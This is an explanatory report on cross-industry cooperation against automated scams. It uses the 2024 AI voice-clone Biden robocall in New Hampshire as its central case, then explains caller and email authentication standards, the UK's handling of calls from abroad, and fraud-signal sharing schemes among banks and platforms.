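# Cooperation among telecoms, email providers, platforms, banks and AI developers against automated scams and deception

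## One deceptive call and the companies it passes through

Organised scams and political deceptions usually pass through several companies before they reach a victim. A fraudster may use an AI developer's service to write a script or clone a voice, contact people through a telecom, email provider or social media platform, and collect money through a bank. Each of these five kinds of company is a layer, and an organised attempt to mislead many people, for money or for political effect, is a deception campaign. Since about 2020, governments in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Australia, Singapore and Canada have pressed the layers to act together against such campaigns, and companies have set up schemes of their own. There is no agreement on what this joint action should involve. A robocall in New Hampshire in January 2024 is a useful example of the difficulty because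 regulators and courts have documented almost every step of it.

### The New Hampshire robocall

A robocall is a call that a machine dials, or one that plays a recorded or artificial voice. On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of the state's voters received one that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and urged them to save their vote for November. The calls also showed a false caller number, a practice known as spoofing.

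The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, reconstructed the preparations from emails, text messages and an interview in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script. On the Saturday morning he emailed it to an acquaintance, a New Orleans magician, who ran it through voice software from the AI company ElevenLabs and sent back two recordings a little over an hour later. The price was $150. Kramer then searched federal election filings for a phone number to display as the caller's and chose that of the treasurer of a group urging people to write Biden's name on the ballot. Fortune (2024) identified her as Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Kramer told investigators that people are more likely to answer a local number.

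ElevenLabs was the company best placed to act before a recording existed. A voice service receives the script and generates the voice, so it could in principle refuse to imitate a sitting president or to read scripts that tell people when to vote. ElevenLabs could not see who would hear the recording or what phone number the calls would show.

Voice Broadcasting, the calling company Kramer hired, had much more information, including the recording and voter list from Saturday, the number from Sunday, and a timetable. With Kramer's permission, it added a closing sentence telling listeners to call Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls. Kramer has said that the company knew nothing of his scheme. That may be true, but asking who owned the number would have exposed the scheme before any calls went out.

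Voice Broadcasting placed the calls using equipment from Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership, and Life handed many of them to Lingo Telecom. Lingo was the originating provider, the phone company that puts a call onto the public network. Intermediate providers may then pass the call along before a terminating provider delivers it. In North America, the originating provider also signs the caller's number digitally under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, and grades how well it knows the caller and the caller's right to use that number. Lingo gave the top grade to all 3,978 calls that the FCC attributed to it.

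Lingo had little basis for the grade. According to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), Life had ticked a box on a one-page form in July 2021, promising to identify its own customers and check their numbers. Lingo first told the FCC that a switch had "inadvertently signed" the calls, and later that its contract with Life was verification enough. The settlement in the FCC's *Order* (2024) records that Lingo also cited its earlier research on Life and Life's traffic over 16 years as a customer, but did nothing further to check the number. Lingo maintained that it had followed every regulation and industry standard. Tech Brew (2024) noted that both Lingo and Life had received robocall warnings before.

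The FCC thought that proper customer checks would probably have uncovered the hoax. This may be slightly optimistic, because Lingo did not listen to the message, and under the signing standard a call whose number fails the check gets a lower grade but is not blocked. A lower grade would still have helped, because terminating providers weigh it with other information when they decide whether to block a call or label it suspicious. Instead, the calls reached those providers, and then voters, with a local number and the strongest assurance available.

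Any defence that waited for complaints had less than an hour to work. Kramer had asked for the calls to begin at 6:15 p.m. Sullivan took her first call from a puzzled recipient at about 6:17, and the last of the 9,581 robocalls went out at 7:12.

Finding the source took longer. In a traceback, each phone company names the company that handed it the call, until the chain reaches the caller. The Industry Traceback Group, run by the trade association USTelecom, had identified Lingo by 31 January. Lingo named Life, and Life named Voice Broadcasting and Kramer in its answer to a subpoena, dated 7 February. On 6 February the FCC ordered Lingo to stop and told all other US providers that they could refuse Lingo's traffic if Lingo did not act within 48 hours. Lingo suspended Life only after learning of the investigation, state officials told NHPR (2024), the state's public radio network. Tracebacks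 work only if providers answer the requests, as the FCC acknowledged in its *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026).

Besides Lingo's 3,978 calls, about 5,600 must have entered the network some other way, and the record does not show how. But shortly before the FCC issued its notice, Lingo reported signing 13,235 of Life's calls showing Sullivan's number, more than Life's total for the whole campaign. The FCC had no time to check this figure and left it out of its calculation.

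### Who paid

On 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after the calls, the FCC confirmed that the legal limits on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI-generated voices. A caller who uses a cloned voice therefore generally needs the recipient's prior consent. The FCC fined Kramer under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which bans showing a misleading caller number with intent to defraud or cause harm, regardless of the message's content. It charged $1,000 for each of 3,000 verified calls, then doubled the total to $6 million because of the gravity of the conduct.

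Lingo faced a proposed fine of $2 million and settled for $1 million in August 2024. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), it also agreed to confirm each customer's identity from independent records and to give the top grade only when it supplied the number itself.

In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 lesser charges of impersonating a candidate (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Kramer admitted commissioning the calls and testified that he wanted to warn people about AI. His lawyers argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the national party had not sanctioned the primary, and that Biden was not a declared candidate in it.

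The League of Women Voters and three voters had meanwhile sued Kramer, Voice Broadcasting, Life and Lingo, but not ElevenLabs. The three companies settled, and Kramer never appeared. In a *Report and Recommendation* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025), a magistrate judge recommended $7,500 for each voter and explained that an acquittal does not bar civil claims, which need less proof. Because Kramer defaulted, the court accepted the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true without testing them at trial. The final order came in November 2025, and Kramer said he would pay neither the $22,500 nor the FCC's fine, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

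The phone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million, but the man who ordered them has refused to pay anything and may be able to hold out on the larger sum. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8-1 that FCC orders imposing fines do not conclusively settle a dispute and that companies need not pay at once, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026). To collect an unpaid fine, the Justice Department must sue within five years of the order and prove the case from scratch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T*.

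### A money scam along the same path

Scams for money use the same companies in a longer sequence that ends with a bank. A common type of investment scam begins with an advert on a social platform, perhaps with an AI-made video of a well-known investor. The platform has access to the advert, the advertiser's account and the details of the card that paid for it. It can reject the advert at review or take it down after people complain.

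People who respond to the advert are soon invited to continue in a private chat. The platform that sold the advert can then no longer see the conversation, and if the messaging app encrypts its chats end to end, its operator can see which accounts are talking but not what they write. Telephone fraud can involve a similar move. *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026) cites official figures that put Japan's losses to telephone fraud at ¥141.42 billion (about $900 million) in 2025, with victims typically receiving an international call and then moving to video chats on the messaging app LINE.

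Next an "adviser" calls, and sometimes talks for an hour. The phone companies see the numbers, the route and the length of the calls. Then the victim logs in to the bank and sends the money. This is an authorised payment scam, in which the victim is tricked into making the payment. Such scams are awkward for banks because the customer, the device and the password are all genuine, so the usual defences against theft do not apply.

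The money lands in a mule account, a bank account that receives stolen money and moves it on. Its holder may have lent or sold it to the fraudsters. The receiving bank can freeze the funds only until they leave, which may happen within minutes. *The DNC Lost Nearly $29,000 to an Email Scammer* (Levinthal, 2026) describes how someone posing by email as Ken Martin, chair of the Democratic National Committee, obtained the money. The committee caught the mistake but recovered only part of the money.

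| Layer | What it sees | What it cannot see | What it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Prompts, scripts, voice samples, the user's account | Who receives the output; any payment; all use of a model that people download and run themselves | The request or the account |
| Telecom, originating | Its customer, the number shown, volume and timing | What the caller says; any payment | The customer's calls, before they spread |
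| Telecom, terminating | The number shown, its signature, complaints from subscribers | Who really placed the call | A call or number; it can also add a warning label |
| Email provider | Sending domain, text, links, copies sent to other users | What follows once the victim replies by phone or app | The message or the sender |
| Platform | Adverts, advertiser accounts, public posts, user reports | Encrypted chats, calls on other networks, the bank transfer | The advert, account or link |
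| Bank, paying | The customer's habits, the payee, the amount, the device | Why the customer is paying, and who is on the phone | The payment, by delay or refusal |
| Bank, receiving | Who opened the account, how fast money comes and goes | The story that the payer believed | The account, if it acts in time |

### Why each piece looks harmless

A scam investment advert resembles thousands of lawful ones. A long call from an unknown number could be from a hospital or a plumber, and people pay new payees every day. These events are suspicious in combination, but no single company sees all of them.

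An example with invented numbers illustrates how combining information from several companies can reduce false positives. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments to new payees, 100 of them scams. Its own test catches 60 of the scams but also stops a tenth of the honest payments, so there are 9,990 false positives, more than 160 for every scam caught. A phone company then tells the bank which payers have just spoken at length to a recently activated number, which is true of 60% of scam victims and 2% of honest payers. If the bank stops only the payments that also fit this pattern, it stops 36 scams and about 200 honest payments. If a platform adds which payers recently clicked on an advert from a brand-new account, which is true of half of the victims and 2% of the others, the bank stops 18 scams and about 4 honest payments.

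Waiting for all three signs turns an alarm that was almost always wrong into one that is mostly right, but the bank then misses 82 of the 100 scams. The true gain would be smaller, because real signs overlap more than these do. The bank has also had to learn whom its customers talk to and which adverts they click on, including customers who did nothing unusual.

Official counts of fraud losses depend on victims coming forward. Altwlkany and colleagues cite the US Federal Trade Commission's figure of $1.1 billion in reported losses to phone fraud in 2025, with a median loss of $1,835, the highest for any contact method. Their abstract attributes the whole sum to robocalls, but the figure also includes fraud by live callers. The FBI's internet crime centre recorded $20.9 billion in losses that year across many types of fraud. Some victims probably reported to both agencies, so adding the two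 figures would count some losses twice.

### Four views on acting together

People who see the New Hampshire call as a failure of checking want phone companies and email providers to verify who is calling or writing, so that nobody can falsely display Kathy Sullivan's number. Others favour voluntary sharing of fraud signals, such as web addresses, phone numbers or bank accounts linked to fraud, because a scam is easiest to recognise when companies combine what each of them sees. A tougher proposal is to make companies pay for the fraud they carry, on the theory that Lingo would not have relied on a tick-box form if it had borne the losses. Some people would limit what companies share about individuals, since a wrong flag passed between companies can leave an innocent person without a phone line or bank account. The disagreement is about whether any of these measures has measurably reduced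 fraud, whether a company will spend money on protection when much of the benefit goes to others or will rely on what they spend, and whether competition law stops rivals from agreeing on whom to block. It is also about how well each proposal would work once AI can write the script, clone the voice and hold the conversation itself.

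## The case for verifying callers and senders

Most defences against phone and email fraud rely on the number or address that a call or message displays. Phone companies block numbers, label them as spam and count complaints against them. If anyone can display any number, these measures penalise the wrong person. If a phone company had blocked Kathy Sullivan's number on the evening of the New Hampshire calls, it would have cut off Sullivan, and the caller could have switched to another number within minutes.

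The FCC, the large phone companies and the large mail providers put verification first. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) gives three uses for a signed caller number: it deters spoofing, helps investigators trace calls, and feeds the software phone companies use to decide which calls to block or label. CTIA, the association of US mobile carriers, told the FCC that signing is an important part of a layered defence, but complained that some companies apply it carelessly. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft reason similarly about email. A mail provider that knows which domain really sent a message can keep a record of how that domain behaves and attribute bad behaviour to the right sender.

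### How a phone company signs a call

An internet engineering group wrote STIR, the general method for verifying callers. The phone industry's Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions worked with the SIP Forum to write SHAKEN, the rules for applying it. In 2019 Congress ordered US phone companies to adopt STIR/SHAKEN, with a main deadline of June 2021. Canada and France have also made it compulsory.

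An internet-based call begins with a call request, a short block of text sent from the caller's phone company to the recipient's. One line holds the number the recipient will see. Software can put any number there, and once the originating provider lets the request through, the other companies that carry the call have traditionally accepted the number without checking it.

Under STIR/SHAKEN, the originating provider adds a token to the request. Suppose an invented bank, Harbour Bank, calls a customer about a strange payment. The token has five main fields:

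| Field | In the bank's call | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Caller number | The bank's main number | Lets the far end detect a change to the displayed number |
| Called number | The customer's number | Stops a fraudster from copying the token onto a call to someone else |
| Time | The second at which the provider signed | Makes an old token useless |
| Attestation | A, B or C | States how much the provider knows about the caller and the number |
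| Origin identifier | A random-looking code | Lets the provider find the customer or equipment behind the call later |

The provider then computes a digital signature from these fields using its private key, a secret number that only it holds. It attaches the token and signature to the call request, along with the web address of its certificate, a file that identifies the company and contains the matching public key.

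At the other end, the terminating provider downloads the certificate, checks that it came from an approved issuer and has not expired, and uses the public key to test the signature. Changing one digit of the token makes the test fail. The provider also compares the two phone numbers in the token with those in the call request and checks that the token is recent, usually no more than about a minute old. If every check passes, some phones show a tick beside the number.

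FCC documents misleadingly describe this process as encryption. The 2026 proposals refer to "encrypting" call information into the token, and the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025) refers to "encrypted information" that the terminating provider decrypts. The token is signed, which protects it against undetected changes, but every company that handles the call can read it. Anyone can download the public key, so a message that this key could decrypt would not be secret. A readable token does little harm while it stays with the call, because those companies need the two phone numbers to connect it. Copies stored elsewhere could expose the numbers to others who don't need them.

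Three kinds of body control who may sign:

- The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority, or STI-GA, sets the rules. The phone industry runs and pays for it.
- The Policy Administrator, a role that the company iconectiv holds, checks applicants and gives successful ones a credential.
- Certification Authorities issue certificates to companies that present the credential. The FCC counted 11 of them in April 2026.

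Certificates expire, so a phone company has to keep presenting its credential to get new ones, and a company that loses the credential soon loses the ability to sign calls. To qualify for the credential, a company needs a current revenue form on file with the FCC, a company code, and an entry in the Robocall Mitigation Database, where phone companies describe what they do against illegal calls. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) explains that US phone companies may take calls directly only from companies in the database.

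These conditions establish that a company exists and has filed the required paperwork. They are a weaker test of honesty, and the bodies in charge have seldom punished dishonest signing. STI-GA reported more than 1,900 participating companies in 2025, including over 550 that joined that year. The Policy Administrator withdrew 99 credentials over unpaid fees and another 99 because companies had not supplied revenue figures, and later restored 60 of the 198. According to the FCC, STI-GA has never permanently withdrawn a credential on its own initiative for false grades. STI-GA told FCC staff that companies facing such complaints had corrected the problems. The FCC suspects that STI-GA has been too lenient and has proposed stricter vetting. That proposal was still pending in July 2026.

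### One bank call, three grades

The grade is the part of the token that depends on judgement. A provider may give an A if it put the call onto the internet-based network, has a direct relationship with a customer it can identify, and has verified that customer's link to the displayed number.

Harbour Bank's daytime calls meet all three conditions. The bank buys its lines from one phone company, which also issued its main number, so that company gives the calls an A.

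In the evenings an outside call centre takes over. It rightly displays the bank's main number so that customers can ring back. The call centre uses a different phone company, which knows the call centre well but has no evidence that it may show the bank's number, so the right grade is B. The call centre could probably earn an A by giving its phone company proof of the bank's permission.

Overnight, a call centre abroad takes over the work. Its calls enter the United States through a gateway provider, a company that receives foreign calls and passes them on. The gateway provider has no relationship with the caller and can vouch only for where the call came in, so it gives the call a C-level attestation.

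All three calls are honest, and the customer sees the same number each time. The grades differ because the phone companies know different amounts, so a terminating provider that blocked everything below an A would block many legitimate business calls. A spoofed call can get an A if the originating provider is careless, as Lingo was, or dishonest. Companies that earn money from the traffic they carry have some reason not to examine it closely.

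*Spoofing Against Spoofing* (Wang, Delavar and colleagues, 2023) argues that the call-signing system solves the wrong problem, because it proves which phone company signed a call, which was never much in doubt, and relies on that company's word about the number. The paper is right about what the signature proves. The terminating provider could confirm that Lingo had signed the New Hampshire calls, but not that Sullivan's number belonged to Lingo's customer. Still, knowing for certain which company made a false statement gives investigators somewhere to start and regulators someone to fine. STI-GA credits signatures with making tracebacks faster for this reason.

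### When the signature gets lost

STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based networks. Many phone companies still have older switching equipment, whose signalling has no place for the token. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025), by Adei, Madathil and colleagues, describes how a call can lose its token. The bank's daytime call could lose its token the same way. The originating provider signs the call with an A and sends it over the internet to a second company. That company has only an old-style link to the third, so it converts the call and drops the token. The third company passes the call over another old link to the customer's provider, which receives it with no grade. The customer's provider cannot tell this call from one that nobody signed, and may label it as spam.

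The token can be lost without anyone in the chain acting in bad faith. Phone companies choose routes largely by cost and reliability, so the next call from the same bank may go by internet all the way. Adei and colleagues add that even companies with modern equipment often end an incoming call and start a new one for billing or routing, which can also strip the token. A fraudster could also choose an old route to lose a poor grade, and the FCC has proposed prohibiting this. More than half of US calls arrived unsigned in early 2025, although some had never been signed.

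The FCC proposed in April 2025 that companies either move to internet-based networks or adopt a way of getting the token across the old ones. Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN* gives the proposed deadline as two years. The industry has published three methods:

1. Two neighbouring companies can agree to pass some of the same information along inside the old signalling. They trust each other by contract, so every pair of neighbours with an old link between them needs an agreement.
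2. The company that is about to lose the token can first upload it to a database on the internet, called a call placement service. A company further along the route looks it up using the caller's and recipient's numbers and puts it back. There are several such databases, and they copy records to one another, so the two companies need not use the same one.
3. Neighbouring companies can agree on a single database to use for their link. This spreads the records less widely, but it fails if any company with an old link on the route has not adopted it.

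The second method is the most flexible, but it creates a privacy problem because the token is readable. Adei and colleagues note that the databases would hold plain-text records of who called whom and when, that each new record goes to every database in the country, and that any phone company with a valid certificate could retrieve records of calls it didn't handle. Nobody could check that all the copies were deleted on time. Their alternative, Sidecar, lets only the companies that handled a call find and read its record, and the record becomes unreadable after it expires if at least one of the machines handling it follows the protocol. Their prototype added a fraction of a second to the time it takes to connect a call. The privacy problem therefore comes from the industry's design and isn't an inherent part of sending the token by a separate route.

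The phone industry is also divided on whether to add caller verification to older, non-internet networks. TransNexus' *Reply comments on FCC proposed rules for non-IP SHAKEN* summarises the positions. The Voice on the Net Coalition, which represents internet calling companies, wanted a compulsory move to internet networks by the end of 2028, or two years after the rules take effect if that is later. It warned against fixes that would be obsolete before anyone installed them. WTA, a group of rural carriers, replied that Congress had expressly allowed for solutions on older networks, so the FCC could not simply order everyone to upgrade.

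The coalition has a point if the upgrade is coming soon. In March 2026 the FCC adopted an order to speed up the retirement of copper lines, which the large carriers welcomed, as USTelecom's *A Giant, Welcome Leap for America's Connected Future* (2026) shows. But the old equipment has stayed in use longer than many predicted. In February, the FCC (2026) attributed this partly to decades-old rules about what phone companies pay one another for calls.

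### Email: SPF, DKIM and DMARC

An email has two sender addresses. The recipient sees one, and mail servers use the other for delivery and error messages, which stays hidden unless someone opens the technical details. The two can differ for good reasons, such as when a bank hires a marketing company to send its newsletter, but for decades nothing stopped a stranger from putting the bank's address in the visible line.

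Three standards now deal with this, and all rely on the domain name system, the public directory where the owner of a domain such as harbourbank.example publishes technical records.

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) is a published list of the servers that may send mail for a domain. The receiving mail provider looks up the list for the domain in the message's hidden return address and checks whether the delivering server is on it.

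DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) is a signature much like the token on a phone call. The sending system signs the message text and some header lines with a private key. The domain owner publishes the public key in the directory, and the receiving provider uses it to confirm that the domain signed the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since.

Neither SPF nor DKIM protects the sender address that the recipient sees. A fraudster can register a domain, say parcel-news.example, set up both standards correctly for it, and send a message whose visible sender is alerts@harbourbank.example. Both checks pass because they verify only parcel-news.example.

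DMARC closes this gap by requiring at least one of the two checks to pass for a domain that matches the visible one. In this case neither does, so the message fails. By default, a subdomain such as mail.harbourbank.example counts as a match for harbourbank.example, but the domain owner can require an exact match. The owner also publishes a request for what receivers should do with messages that fail: nothing, put them in the spam folder, or reject them. Receivers can send the owner regular reports of who has been using the domain, which is often how a company discovers a forgotten billing system that sends mail in its name.

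Email authentication can also fail in transit, as caller verification can on an old phone link. If a customer forwards mail from a university address to a personal one, the university's server delivers the bank's message. That server is not on the bank's list, so SPF fails. The DKIM signature usually survives forwarding, but it breaks when a mailing list adds a footer to the message. This is one reason careful domain owners start by asking receivers to take no action on failures, then read the reports and tighten the request later.

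Email is easier to verify than phone calls in one respect, because Harbour Bank controls the directory entry for its own domain and can state directly which mail is its own. For calls, the bank depends on a phone company to vouch for it and on all the other phone companies to refuse strangers who ask to show the bank's number.

Publishing these records was voluntary, and many senders did not do it until the largest mail providers made it a condition of delivery. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts to use both SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC record, and make the domain shown to recipients match the one verified by SPF or DKIM. Google counts mail from all of a company's subdomains together, and a sender that reaches the threshold once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. Bulk senders must also offer one-click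 unsubscribing for marketing mail and keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time but did not specify a daily figure. Microsoft followed in May 2025 for its consumer services, such as Outlook.com and Hotmail, with the same 5,000-message threshold.

Even a DMARC record that asks receivers to do nothing about failures satisfies the rules, so a bank can meet Google's conditions without asking any mail provider to reject mail that falsely uses its name. Still, three companies introduced these rules without a law, and senders all over the world had to follow because so many of their customers use those companies' services. No phone company could do the same, because none receives enough of the world's calls to dictate terms to the rest.

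### Registries of text-message names

Text messages can show a name, such as a bank's or a delivery company's, instead of a number. The sender chooses this name, and phones group messages by it, so a false message using a bank's name appears in the same thread as the bank's real ones. In late 2021 and early 2022, about 790 customers of the Singaporean bank OCBC lost about S$13.7 million after receiving such messages.

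Singapore has a registry of text-message sender names, run by the organisation that manages the country's internet domain names. An organisation that wants to send texts under a name must register it, prove its identity with its Singaporean business number, and send its messages through a licensed aggregator, a company that delivers texts in bulk for others. The aggregators and phone companies check the name on each message against the registry. Registration became compulsory at the end of January 2023, and phone companies began to replace unregistered names with the label "Likely-SCAM". Since July 2024 most government agencies have used a single name, gov.sg, so that people have fewer names to remember.

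A registry of sender names works without signatures or certificates because a limited number of companies deliver texts with sender names into a country, and the regulator can license them all. It covers only names, so a fraudster can still text from an ordinary number or use a messaging app outside the registry. Australia passed a law for its own registry in 2024.

### Britain's alternative: hide what nobody has checked

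Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, decided in 2024 not to require a signing system for the time being. *Tackling scam calls from abroad*, its statement of 15 July 2026, sets out its approach and concentrates on the point where foreign calls enter the country.

Since January 2025, Ofcom has expected phone companies to block most calls from abroad that show a British landline number, because landline calls normally start in the UK. Mobile numbers, which begin with +447, were exempt because people legitimately use their mobiles to call home while abroad. Some phone companies reported that scammers had responded by switching to mobile numbers. When Ofcom asked the mobile operators for figures in early 2026, calls from abroad with a +447 number outnumbered those the operators knew to be genuine by about six to one. Not all of the rest were spoofed, because some internet calling services legitimately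 use +447 numbers from data centres abroad, and nobody can reliably tell those calls from spoofed ones.

Whether a roaming call can be checked depends on the foreign network. On a 4G or 5G connection, the call normally travels back through the caller's own British operator, which confirms the number as it connects the call. On older 2G and 3G networks, the call may instead pass through a chain of carriers that have no dealings with the caller's operator. Scam calls and calls from foreign fixed lines can enter the same way.

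From 15 July 2027, the first British company to receive such an unverified call must mark the +447 number as withheld, but the call will still go through. Ofcom expects this to work because people are warier of withheld numbers. Its February 2026 survey suggests that they are, but only somewhat, with 24% saying they were likely to answer an unfamiliar British mobile number and 17% a withheld one. Only 8% said they were likely to answer an unfamiliar foreign number, so a scammer whose number is withheld is still more likely to get an answer than one who shows a foreign number. A plain warning might work better than "withheld", but Ofcom says differences between phones and networks make it hard to require one.

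The original plan, on which Ofcom consulted in 2025, would also have had British operators route roaming calls on older networks back to Britain for checking, then restore the numbers of genuine customers. Ofcom dropped this proposal after collecting more evidence. Each operator has several hundred foreign partners, many carrying substantial traffic, and would have had to renegotiate far more agreements than Ofcom had assumed. Many of those partners had lost interest in the ageing technology involved. BT argued that the benefits would shrink every year as 4G and 5G spread, and VodafoneThree wanted at least two to three years to do the work. Ofcom concluded that customers would face higher prices or less investment elsewhere to support a service that fewer and fewer of them needed.

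This decision disadvantages some honest callers. A traveller on an old network will appear as an unknown caller, and the call may not reach a family member whose phone rejects anonymous calls. Ofcom expects few such cases and thinks people can use a messaging app instead. Internet calling companies were less satisfied, because their customers' +447 numbers may stay hidden permanently. Ofcom replied that they could switch to landline numbers or use authorised routes into the country.

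The consumer group Which? wanted Ofcom to go further and block unverified calls, and complained that it had rejected the idea without estimating the cost. Poland, Oman and Saudi Arabia already check in real time whether a number's owner is abroad. Ofcom considered such checks too slow and complicated for Britain, partly because customers can keep their numbers when they switch operators, so a check may have to go through several companies. It was also uneasy about a central database of everyone who is out of the country, which burglars could use. It left open the possibility of blocking unverified calls later, once fewer genuine calls depend on the old networks.

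Ofcom's other tool, the Do Not Originate list, is simpler. It contains numbers that banks and public bodies use only to receive calls, such as the one printed on the back of a bank card. Phone companies block any call that displays a listed number, since such a call cannot be genuine. The United States has similar lists, and in 2025 the FCC extended the duty to use them to every company along a call's route. This test is about as close to certain as any in this field, but it cannot protect a number that its owner also uses to make calls, such as Sullivan's personal number.

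### Permission to use a number

The people who run these systems do not claim that the systems detect fraud. STI-GA writes that STIR/SHAKEN "was never meant to be a silver bullet". Ofcom accepts that scammers can buy genuine British SIM cards and discard them after use, and that people may come to trust visible mobile numbers too much. Email has the same weakness. The owner of harbourbank-security.example can pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC because the owner controls that domain. A caller with a cloned voice and a properly obtained number would also pass every check.

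Wang and colleagues propose a way to check a caller's number without relying on the phone company's word. The recipient's phone automatically calls the displayed number back and sends a short code, which only a phone that holds the number can receive and return as keypad tones. They built working versions for landline, mobile and internet phones that need no certificates and no cooperation from foreign governments. The method needs new software at both ends or in the networks, assumes that the attacker cannot intercept calls, and proves only that the caller holds the number.

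Supporters of verification reasonably reply that a fraudster who must use a real number or domain has something to lose. Companies can count complaints against it, block it without harming a bystander, and ask who sold it. But if a new identity costs a few dollars and takes a few minutes to get, verification mostly gives investigators a better record of the fraud. How much it hinders fraudsters therefore depends on whether the companies that issue numbers, domains and accounts check who their customers are, so the FCC has begun to propose stricter customer checks alongside stricter call signing.

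## The case for sharing fraud signals voluntarily

A fraudster with a genuine phone number or a properly registered domain passes every verification check. Often, some company already knows that the number or domain is being used for fraud. A victim may have reported it to a bank that morning, while the phone company and the platform keep serving the fraudster because nobody has told them. Google, Meta, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA, a non-profit network of companies and public bodies) and similar organisations think this scattered knowledge is the main obstacle to stopping scams. They want companies to share fraud signals voluntarily, and governments to remove the legal risks of doing so.

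ACAMS's *Cross-Sector Fraud Information Sharing* (2026), a briefing from an association of anti-money-laundering specialists, makes the common argument that what each company learns stays within its own sector, so hardly anyone can stop a scam in progress. Meta's head of counter-fraud says in *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) that scammers "exploit gaps between companies and platforms". Some survey evidence supports this. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), Gallup found that Americans encounter scams as commonly by phone call and text message as on social media, email and messaging apps. Meta, JPMorganChase and AT&T helped pay for the survey, and each has an interest in showing that the problem is not mainly its own.

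Supporters also argue that willing companies can act faster than regulators. In Taiwan, fraudsters imitated the parcel-delivery pages of convenience stores, and whenever defenders blocked one domain, they registered another with a slightly different spelling. Meta blocked more than 10,000 of these domains, some before fraudsters had used them against its users. No regulator could write a rule for each one. Ofcom consulted on spoofed +447 numbers in 2025, and its rule takes effect in July 2027. By contrast, a sharing pilot between Meta and two British banks led to about 20,000 account removals in six months. This comparison slightly favors the pilot, because Ofcom's rule will apply across the industry and the pilot involved only two banks.

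Passing on a customer's details may breach data protection law, agreeing with rivals on whom to block may breach competition law, and a wrongly blocked business may sue. A task force convened by ACAMS calls legal uncertainty a central barrier. Companies that favour voluntary sharing therefore ask for laws that permit it and protect those who act in good faith, while supporters of tougher rules want laws that compel action or make companies pay when they fail. Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) lists five US bills that the company supports and describes them as a way to coordinate a national response and go after the criminal organisations behind scams.

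Companies can share a fraud signal more widely when it doesn't identify a customer. A web address usually doesn't, so a company can give it to hundreds of others. Bank account numbers and phone call records are personal data, so companies share them with fewer partners and on stricter terms.

### A common pool: the Global Signal Exchange

Oxford Information Labs owns the Global Signal Exchange, a British non-profit that collects web addresses, domains, email addresses and IP addresses as fraud signals. Google founded it with GASA and the DNS Research Federation, which runs a large database on internet abuse. Verified members can add signals, retrieve them, or both.

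Suppose an analyst at a British insurer finds a fake parcel-delivery page. The insurer belongs to Cifas, a fraud prevention service with nearly 800 member organisations, so the analyst adds the address to Scamlink, Cifas's store of signals for its members. Cifas (2026) announced in July that it now passes these signals to the exchange. The exchange's software compares the address with signals from other members and may show that the same machine hosts forty fake shops. Google, Microsoft and Meta, all members, can take the address from the exchange, check it against their own policies and block it. The exchange itself blocks nothing, and members do not have to act on the signals they receive.

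*The new Global Signal Exchange will help fight scams and fraud* (Storey and Zebarjadi, 2024) describes the first test, in which Google shared more than 100,000 web addresses of bad online shops and received a million signals. Google began with addresses it had already acted on under its own scam policies, a sensible precaution because a mistaken entry in a shared pool can lead many companies to block the same innocent business. Google later reported receiving over 16 million signals and sharing over 7 million.

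The exchange launched in January 2025 with 40 million signals. Google Cloud Community's *Let's stop chasing ghosts* reports that it passed a billion with the help of more than 50 data feeds. By July 2026 it held 1.3 billion. These totals are easy to misread because the DNS Research Federation's platform already held over 40 million signals before the launch, and connecting another large feed can expand a pool very quickly. Many scam sites last only a few days, so much of the stock is probably out of date.

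Lucien Taylor, who co-founded the exchange, accepts that its size matters "only if partners can act on" the signals (Tarre, 2026, *Global Signal Exchange hailed as fraud sharing model*). In June 2026 the exchange added a tool that lets members send feedback in bulk. Without feedback, the insurer's analyst would never learn whether anyone blocked the suspected fake page, or whether it belonged to a real shop with a bad website.

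A pool can also reveal patterns that no contributor could see alone. The exchange publishes league tables of where abuse occurs, which put some pressure on the companies listed without involving a regulator. Oxford Information Labs analysed nearly 30 million domain signals and found that gambling content accounted for 48.1% of the most explicitly harmful group.

### A reciprocal link with one platform: FIRE

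Meta's Fraud Intelligence Reciprocal Exchange (FIRE) connects Meta directly with banks and other partners. Banks hear from victims after the money has gone, so they can often confirm that a website or advert was fraudulent. Meta can then look for the accounts that promoted it. Meta (2024) described the pilot with NatWest and Metro Bank. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) and its successor in August added three more cases.

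| What partners supplied | What Meta found | What Meta removed |
|---|---|---|
| 185 web addresses | Scam accounts, including a network selling fake concert tickets | About 20,000 accounts |
| Information on a suspected network | Fake profiles of Japanese women who claimed to want relationships with millennial and older men | Over 15,000 accounts, pages and groups |
| Information on a suspected network | People posing as US military officials and bank executives to promote investments | Over 3,000 accounts and pages |
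| A set of advertising accounts | Adverts about government benefits and home repairs, aimed at people aged 50 and over | Over 10,000 accounts and other assets |

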